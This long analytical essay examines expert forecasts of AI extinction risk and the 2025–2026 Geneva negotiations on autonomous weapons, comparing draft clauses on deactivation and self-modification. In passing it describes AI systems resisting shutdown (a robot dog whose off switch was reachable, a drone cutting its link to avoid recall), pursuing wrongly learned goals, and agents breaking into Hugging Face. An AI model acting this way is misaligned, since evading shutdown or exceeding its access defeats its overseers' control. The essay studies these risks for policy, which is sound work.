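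The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every few weeks or months. Its ninth survey took place in May and June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with a 25% chance of extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But Amodei had said that things might go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

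| Who estimated it, and when | What happens | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
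| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% |

The LEAP experts' forecasts depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress to 2030 was slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and 10% if it was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work. Those figures are close to the 2.1% and 12% that superforecasters and experts, respectively, gave in 2022. This could mean that the two groups had disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve.

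In the 2023 exercise, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. This suggests that different expectations about AI's capabilities don't explain their disagreement about risk. Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

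Even a careful forecaster can misreport such answers. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" path by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers complained. The two are different quantities, since a member who was certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it.

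### How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys were no better at forecasting AI progress. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected machines to need another 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The researchers have also moved up the year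 by which they give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest.

This record weakens any reassurance that depends on powerful AI being far away. It doesn't show that the higher extinction estimates are correct, because someone can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of AI. In a 2025 follow-up to the tournament, the institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their level of worry about AI. So the short-term results can't settle which group to believe about 2100.

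### Two pictures of a machine

Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 replies, two-thirds of them from academics. He asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements, and found that their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that the risks were overstated. The other group saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

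One of the statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", concerns a problem close to that of recalling weapons. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29.

Field suggests that many experts are less concerned because they don't know the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the theory behind instrumental goals. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

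That could also work in reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field surveyed only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. They also knew somewhat less about the engineering of current systems than the others did, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

The disagreement between the two pictures is only partial. In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

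### Whether anyone asked about autonomous weapons

None of the main extinction questions in these surveys mentions autonomous weapons. Most specify no cause beyond AI, so a researcher who feared an engineered disease and one who feared captured drones would have given the same kind of answer. A median of 10% therefore doesn't show how likely respondents thought it was that autonomous weapons would cause extinction.

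AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much concern several AI scenarios deserved. One resembled the fear of autonomous weapons turning on people. In it, a powerful AI whose makers had set its goals wrongly caused a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons, though the AI in that example develops its own weapons instead of capturing an army's. According to Portfolio, 46% of respondents to the latest survey thought this scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information.

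LEAP did ask about the causes of AI disasters, but only much smaller ones. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. An accident on the scale of the 1988 airliner shootdown would meet the death threshold if an autonomous weapon caused it. These are forecasts of deadly mistakes and misuse, which can happen without an AI turning against people.

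Weapons also came first in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its 272 experts answered several rounds of questions anonymously and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Asked for their top three concerns among 24 risks, 26.8% chose "weapons and cyberattacks". But NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes this category as people using AI to develop cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the experts who chose it may not have been thinking of drones.

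The study's experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. A wave of computer fraud could qualify without killing anyone, so this finding is not an extinction forecast, though it too is easy to mistake for one.

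The best evidence of what AI researchers think about the weapons themselves comes from a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. They asked 524 people who had published at the top machine-learning conferences whether researchers should do various kinds of military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics.

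The respondents clearly objected to more than just helping armies, but a researcher can oppose building a weapon without expecting it to rebel. The researcher could object because the weapon might kill civilians, or because a machine should never decide to kill a person. Either reason would be enough without any risk of extinction. The survey also predates the war in Ukraine, which may have changed some minds about military work.

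To measure how much autonomous weapons add to the risk, survey designers would have to ask respondents for two probabilities of extinction, one if armies field the weapons in large numbers and one if they don't. Nobody seems to have done this, and AI researchers might not be the best people to ask, since much of the answer depends on military command networks and on how governments behave in a crisis.

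### What the public statements asked for

The main open letters treat autonomous weapons and AI extinction risk almost entirely separately. The July 2015 letter on weapons, which Toby Walsh helped publish, sought a ban only on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. It warned of an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and of their use for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. People give the orders in all of these cases, and the letter didn't predict extinction.

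In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions nuclear war only as a comparison. It does not explain how AI would cause extinction or call for any particular law, which probably made it easier to sign.

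The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, together with people from outside computer science, including Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its introduction lists possible extinction and threats to national security among the dangers, but not autonomous weapons, which armies could have kept buying under the proposed prohibition.

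Stuart Russell signed all three. He evidently thinks both dangers are real, but the texts he signed contain no claim that one leads to the other. The 2023 signatures are not expert support for the idea that armed drones will rebel, because the statement doesn't make that claim.

The warnings of September 2026 were mostly about control of advanced AI. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Palisade Research, the organisation behind the robot dog experiment, then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade admits that the interviewees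 are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

David Krueger, who runs a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, mentioned military use in passing. He told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including "who to kill in a war", as an example of how people are handing power to machines generally.

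### Guesses that nobody can score

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain can be checked against hundreds of days. Harford (2026) complains in *The problem with P(doom)* that people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads make up a number. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that these are not.

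Extinction forecasts have no past cases to be checked against, and waiting for the outcome will barely help, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction and survival would be only weak evidence. If one forecaster puts extinction this century at 0.38% and another at 10%, they give survival probabilities of 99.62% and 90%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

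In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine the ways someone could justify a probability of existential risk from AI. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no record of any species building a machine superior to itself. An engineer can calculate the risk of a part failing from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI takeover. That leaves subjective judgement, and they think expressing it as a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

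A defender of the estimates can reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement, because ignoring a danger in effect treats its probability as very low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late. The estimates are still useful as a record of opinion and how it changes. But they can't support fine distinctions, and it would be a mistake to treat 10% as a measurement, especially when the same researchers give higher answers to a narrower question.

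More estimates of the same kind won't help much. Researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the overall figure was 10%. But the models were trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about AI catastrophe and quite possibly these surveys, so their answers are hardly independent of the human estimates.

### Marketing and distraction

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people the forecasts might be "a marketing strategy, at least in part". Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged a similar suspicion in her Palisade interview by pointing out that the laboratory pays her.

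Commercial interest is a fair reason to discount what a chief executive says about extinction. It is a much weaker reason to discount the surveys, because most respondents have no frontier model to sell. It also doesn't explain the view of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone didn't seem unreasonable. Commercial interest can also lead a company to play the danger down if it wants fewer rules. Véliz herself relies more on the disagreement between predictions. She thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, but that such scattered predictions mainly show that people are "clueless".

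Scientific American has a different complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. One could add civilians killed by drones, like the three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. There is little sign that talk of extinction has drawn AI researchers' attention away from present harms. In AI Impacts' latest survey, far more of them were seriously concerned about false information, manipulation of public opinion and control by authoritarian governments than about an AI with the wrong goals.

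Warnings about extinction don't seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read news headlines about AI wiping out humanity. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators and diplomats might react differently, because a committee that spends its session on extinction has less time for anything else.

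## Whether the fear of rebellion justifies a treaty

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The treaty's protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Supporters of a new protocol on autonomous weapons mostly cite the danger to civilians, but the experts who drafted possible rules also included several clauses that would apply to a machine escaping its users' control.

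### What the Geneva draft would require

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which any state party can attend, did the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) lists elements for a possible agreement. By then, the experts had accepted the text only provisionally and had not decided whether it would be binding. The text builds on international humanitarian law (IHL), which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions in attack.

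One clause bans the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as international humanitarian law requires. It would still allow some unpredictable behavior, such as a drone's choice of route over open sea, because the law governs what the drone hits. The clause would probably rule out a system like the one Colijn and Podar imagined, which was told to reduce gunfire noise and began attacking fireworks.

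A related measure would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make without human approval. Scharre's hypothetical drone with six missiles could destroy six friendly radars, but only one if it needed new approval after each attack. In the disputed strait, if each navy had 20 boats and no boat could fire more than three shots without approval, a false alarm could lead to at most 120 unapproved shots. Neither navy would want to adopt such a limit alone, because the enemy's boats would keep firing. A treaty could bind both, though the draft lets each state choose its own numbers.

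Under the clause closest to a rule against rebellion, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while in use. This would restrict weapons that keep learning after deployment, but it wouldn't cover one that had learned the wrong goal in training. The program that ran past the coin in CoinRun hadn't changed its instructions, and a drone could cut its radio link to avoid a recall without changing its instructions either.

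Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a munition with no radio could comply by carrying a self-destruct timer. The draft also doesn't require an off switch that the weapon's own software can't reach. The lack of one was the weak point of the robot dog in Palisade's experiment.

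The draft includes a measure against automation bias, which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but nothing specific about hacking or spoofing. The experts' 2019 guiding principles mentioned both.

### What survived in September 2026

On the evening of Friday 4 September the experts "stopped the clock" so that they could finish late while formally keeping to the deadline, and they adopted their final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) in the night. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch writes in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the report keeps a definition of the weapons, affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply with IHL. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The report no longer refers to design and development, to ethics, or to whether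 the weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and it covers only IHL instead of international law as a whole.

The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit seems to have stayed in the adopted text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies it as paragraph 32 of the July draft, and Türkiye cited that paragraph as part of the text a few hours before the adoption. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the session, Türkiye added that such clauses only reflected duties states already had.

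Delegations probably removed the clause on self-modification. Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters that evening. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the November conference, France said the report was missing several elements, including limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters. Its statement appears in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Unless France meant only that the clause lacked detail, delegations must have removed it on the last night. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch said that timely deactivation was missing, which is weak evidence that it remained.

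Türkiye's interpretation shows why the self-modification clause was hard to write. Türkiye said that weapons should stay free to act on their own within parameters a person had authorised, including for "self-protection". A treaty would have to let a drone dodge a missile but not ignore a recall to a dangerous airfield, although both actions protect the drone.

The chair had already dropped a clause on making, acquiring and stockpiling weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The final definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon with two modes, like the Mini Harpy, would therefore presumably meet the definition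 even when a person was approving its attacks.

### How China and the United States draw the line

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to the experts a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: lethal force, no human control at any point in the mission, no means of termination, indiscriminate killing, and evolution, meaning that the weapon learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Evolution and the lack of any means of termination come directly from the fear of rebellion.

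On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it. The ban would not cover a weapon that evolved beyond anyone's expectations but had an off switch, or one that had no off switch but attacked only tanks.

The 2023 American directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many of these weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended has to stop or get input from its operator.

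| | Geneva draft, December 2025 | China's unacceptable category | American directive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a way for it to disable itself | Unacceptable if nothing can end the mission | People can deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour |
| Learning in use | No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Unacceptable if it evolves beyond expectations | Permitted, but changes require new tests |
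| Unforeseen effects | No use if people can't anticipate and limit them as IHL requires | Unacceptable if it kills indiscriminately | Testing and, for many weapons, senior review |
| Legal force | None yet | None; a proposal | Binds American forces until the Pentagon changes it |

In practice the directive requires more of an army than China's category does, because it applies to weapons that somebody might actually build. But a government can revise its own directive quickly. President Trump's June memorandum set a deadline for updating this one that fell the day before the experts finished in Geneva.

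### The outcome of 21 November 2026

The CCW's review conference was supposed to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty and wanted to finish within a year. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to the proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a second-hand account of a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States and Israel as opponents too.

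A News reported that the states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, which could include making it a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had rejected "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrictions on the rest.

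*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington preferred something like guidelines because it considered existing international humanitarian law adequate. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. At the same meeting, the United States was more positive about further technical work and asked for a mandate of several years with specialist subgroups.

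Most states want more than this, though the published totals measure different things. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130 that favoured a binding instrument. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a government can support that resolution without accepting that the instrument must be binding.

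The majority can call a conference on a new protocol without the objectors' consent. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, such a conference must meet if a majority of the parties agree to a proposal for one. That takes 65 of the 128 parties. But no state has to join the resulting protocol, and a treaty without the United States or Russia would not cover two of the armies whose weapons people most fear.

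### Whether harm to civilians is reason enough

A government could support a treaty without believing that any machine will ever rebel. Stop Killer Robots points to autonomous weapons already in use in Ukraine, and to reports linking military AI more broadly to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. The Red Cross doubts that armies could often use autonomous weapons against people without a serious risk of breaking the law, partly because the weapons might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

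The longest version of this case is a 2016 report by Human Rights Watch, which adds that it could be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack. A machine can't legally commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. A commander who neither ordered nor foresaw the attack might also escape punishment, and victims would struggle to sue the manufacturer. Critics had answered that armies could use the weapons only in places such as deserts and the open sea. Human Rights Watch replied that people once defended cluster munitions in the same way, before armies used them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

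Parts of the report are dated. Human Rights Watch thought it wasn't credible to assume that machines would learn to interpret a person's behaviour well enough to tell a fighter from a civilian, and AI has since become much better at interpreting images and speech. Still, a model that does this well in a data centre may be too large to run on a cheap drone. The report's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how accurate the machines are.

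Harm to civilians is a sounder basis for a treaty than rebellion because investigators can check it, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Nobody has comparable evidence of a weapon disobeying its users. Mentioning rebellion may also make a proposal easier to dismiss. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) want fear of extreme risks to help build support for regulation, but even they set aside "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity".

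The argument for a treaty also affects what it would contain. To protect civilians, the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would have forbidden sending an autonomous drone to a petrol station. Neither rule would do much to prevent disobedience, because a drone that attacked only tanks could comply with both and still fail to respond to a recall. Someone who feared rebellion would care more about off switches, whether the weapons keep learning while in use, and which computers could send them orders.

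### Whether a small chance of extinction is enough

Some people answer that the treaty would be worthwhile even if rebellion were very unlikely, because extinction would be so bad. To test this, one needs the chance that AI causes extinction (*P*), the share of that chance that runs through autonomous weapons (*w*), and the fraction of that share that a treaty would remove (*r*). The treaty then reduces the chance of extinction by

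$$P \times w \times r$$

If *P* is 5% and *w* and *r* are each 10%, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If *w* and *r* are each 1% instead, it is 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 200,000. Surveys provide estimates only for *P*, and those estimates often include permanent disempowerment. The values for *w* and *r* are guesses.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Reduction if *w* and *r* are both 10% | Reduction if *w* and *r* are both 1% |
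|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 0.0038 points | 0.000038 points |
| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | 0.05 points | 0.0005 points |
| 10% (AI researchers, 2024) | 0.1 points | 0.001 points |

The survey figures in the table for the first number differ by a factor of about 26, while lowering both of the other numbers from 10% to 1% reduces the result by a factor of 100. The two numbers nobody has measured therefore matter more in this calculation than the first, which people argue about most.

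A supporter could accept the lower guess and still argue for a treaty. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of 0.0005 percentage points would save 40,000 lives on average, and one of 0.05 points would save four million. Saving 40,000 lives would easily justify the effort of negotiating a treaty. But if the treaty also left a country less able to defend itself, and 100,000 more people died in a war as a result, those deaths would exceed the number of lives saved under the lower guess, though they would be far fewer than the number saved under the higher one.

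The treaty might also increase the risk. If careful states gave up the weapons while reckless ones kept them, or if armies turned to less visible uses of AI, *r* could be negative. With *P* at 5%, *w* at 10% and *r* at −1%, the treaty would add 0.005 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The surveys give no evidence on whether *r* is positive or negative.

Kritski and Almeida draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people should let the anticipation of danger guide them when a technology threatens the continuation of human life. His argument is a good reason to investigate a danger before it is certain, but a poor guide to choosing between two policies that could each end in disaster. Opponents of the treaty can also imagine a disaster, such as conquest by a dictator whose army kept its autonomous weapons.

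The same argument is stronger for other policies. A rule for AI laboratories that cut the total 5% risk by just a hundredth would reduce it by 0.05 percentage points, as much as the weapons treaty would on the generous assumptions. This gives anyone concerned mainly about extinction a reason to ask whether diplomats' time would do more good elsewhere. But the two efforts don't necessarily compete, since many of the officials who negotiate about weapons would not otherwise be regulating laboratories.

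### Whether a weapons treaty would prepare for AGI

A treaty could be useful practice even if it did little to reduce the risk of extinction directly. Aguirre's parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI suggest that governments able to limit one might find it easier to limit the other. They would already have agreed on what human control means, and officials from rival countries would know each other. Some of the Geneva clauses could carry over almost unchanged. A rule that a system mustn't change its own mission without human involvement, or that people must be able to deactivate it in time, would be at least as useful for a powerful AI agent as for a drone.

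So far, though, the Geneva talks have also set a discouraging precedent. After twelve years they have produced no binding rule, and the clause most relevant to AGI seems to have been dropped in the last hours of drafting. If rival states conclude from the talks that a few of them can easily delay any limit on AI, a failed weapons treaty could make an AGI treaty harder to get.

The two problems also differ in ways that limit how much governments could learn. Private companies build the most capable AI in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count, whereas small workshops can build autonomous drones from hobby parts. An AGI agreement might also start with a few countries instead of 128. Kritski and Almeida report that American and Chinese officials met in May 2026 to discuss AI, so such talks didn't have to wait for a weapons protocol.

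### What a weapons treaty would miss

The CCW covers weapons in armed conflict, while a hostile general AI would presumably come from a laboratory in peacetime. The table compares the five fears with the Geneva drafts.

| Fear | What the drafts offer | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Tests, training, limits on area and targets | Any required level of accuracy |
| Capture by an enemy | Very little | Hacking, spoofing, corrupted training data |
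| A wrong goal | Timely deactivation; in December, limits on self-modification | Goals that the weapon learned wrongly before launch |
| Runaway interaction | Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | Ways for enemies to stop a battle together |
| A hostile general AI | Fewer loosely controlled weapons for it to take over | Laboratories, cyber agents, planning tools and piloted weapons |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fired no weapon and took no part in an armed conflict, so the treaty wouldn't have applied to them. A program that recommends targets to officers would also fall outside the definition, as long as the officers made the actual decisions. The final report doesn't cover design and development, which leaves out more of the risk, because misaligned goals generally arise in training.

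The gap is narrower for a general-purpose model that sends targets straight to armed drones. The experts' December definition covers an integrated combination of weapons and "technological components", which could include a model and the drones it directs. A treaty with this definition might therefore cover the arrangement that comes closest to meeting the requirements for a revolt, but only after a state had connected the model to the drones, and only if other states found out.

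Anyone who fears a hostile general AI therefore has a reason to support a weapons treaty, but a stronger reason to want rules for the companies that train advanced models. Presenting the treaty as protection against AI takeover would be a mistake, because governments might then believe they had dealt with the problem.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of early action can point to a weapon that the CCW's members banned before it came into wide use. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to deployment. The American armed forces had several laser programmes, and a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The United States had resisted a ban for years but changed its position shortly before the final talks. No army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale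 since.

The protocol shows that states can act without waiting for thousands of victims. But doctors already knew what a strong laser does to a retina, and anybody could test the device. Advocates of the ban had to predict only that armies would use a weapon that already worked. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons because they may rebel also has to predict that engineers will build machines with abilities that no fielded weapon has.

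Armies also lost little by giving up blinding lasers. They kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol doesn't forbid blinding as a side effect of a legitimate use. Autonomy is far more useful to them because it lets weapons keep working when communications are jammed. A ban modelled on the laser protocol would be easiest to agree on if it covered a narrow category of weapons with little military value, such as those that nobody can switch off. China proposed roughly this, but such a ban would change little because few armies would have built these weapons anyway.

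### The case against a treaty

Verification may be the hardest problem. An autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can have the same airframe, camera and warhead and differ only in their software. If 5% of a large fleet violated the treaty, inspectors who examined 50 drones at random would have a good chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Inspectors would have to recognise a violation, and an army could install forbidden software the day after they left. Reading the code would help them spot violations, but Türkiye has stated that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

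A treaty can do some good without inspections, but the history is mixed. Kritski and Almeida cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of fear leading to a global norm. That treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining it. For autonomous weapons, the best evidence may come after an attack. Investigators learned a good deal from the missing antennas and the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, though an army expecting an investigation would encrypt its computers.

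A state that obeyed the treaty might lose battles to one that cheated. Its drones would crash or turn back when the enemy jammed them, while the cheater's would continue. Human operators also can't react fast enough to stop a large missile attack. India told the September meeting that states face different security situations and that rules shouldn't hinder legitimate research. These objections are serious against a complete ban but weaker against the Geneva drafts, which would let armies keep autonomous weapons within limits and allow a self-destruct timer in place of a radio link.

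Armies would give up especially little by adopting measures against rebellion, since no commander wants a weapon that disobeys. But this weakens the case for putting the measures in a treaty. States need treaties mainly to restrain actions that benefit one state and harm others, and each state already has reason to build drones that obey a recall order. That self-interest may not be enough in an arms race. A government that rushed out an unsafe weapon would get the military benefit, while other countries would share the danger if the weapon started a war. A common rule would then benefit all of them, including the government tempted to break it.

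Opponents of a treaty also argue that existing law is sufficient. IHL applies to all weapons, including new ones, and already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Many states also have a duty to review the legality of new weapons before using them. This position is reasonable for attacks on civilians, and the dispute is mainly over whether general principles are precise enough to guide engineers and commanders.

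The case for relying on international humanitarian law (IHL) is less convincing for loss of control. IHL mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and has few rules that apply to a weapon that accidentally kills its own crew. It also does not govern the decision to go to war, which falls under the United Nations Charter. By narrowing the final report to IHL, the experts left out the body of law most relevant to a war that machines start by accident. They now have until 2028 to produce an instrument, and France has asked them to revisit weapons that change their own mission.
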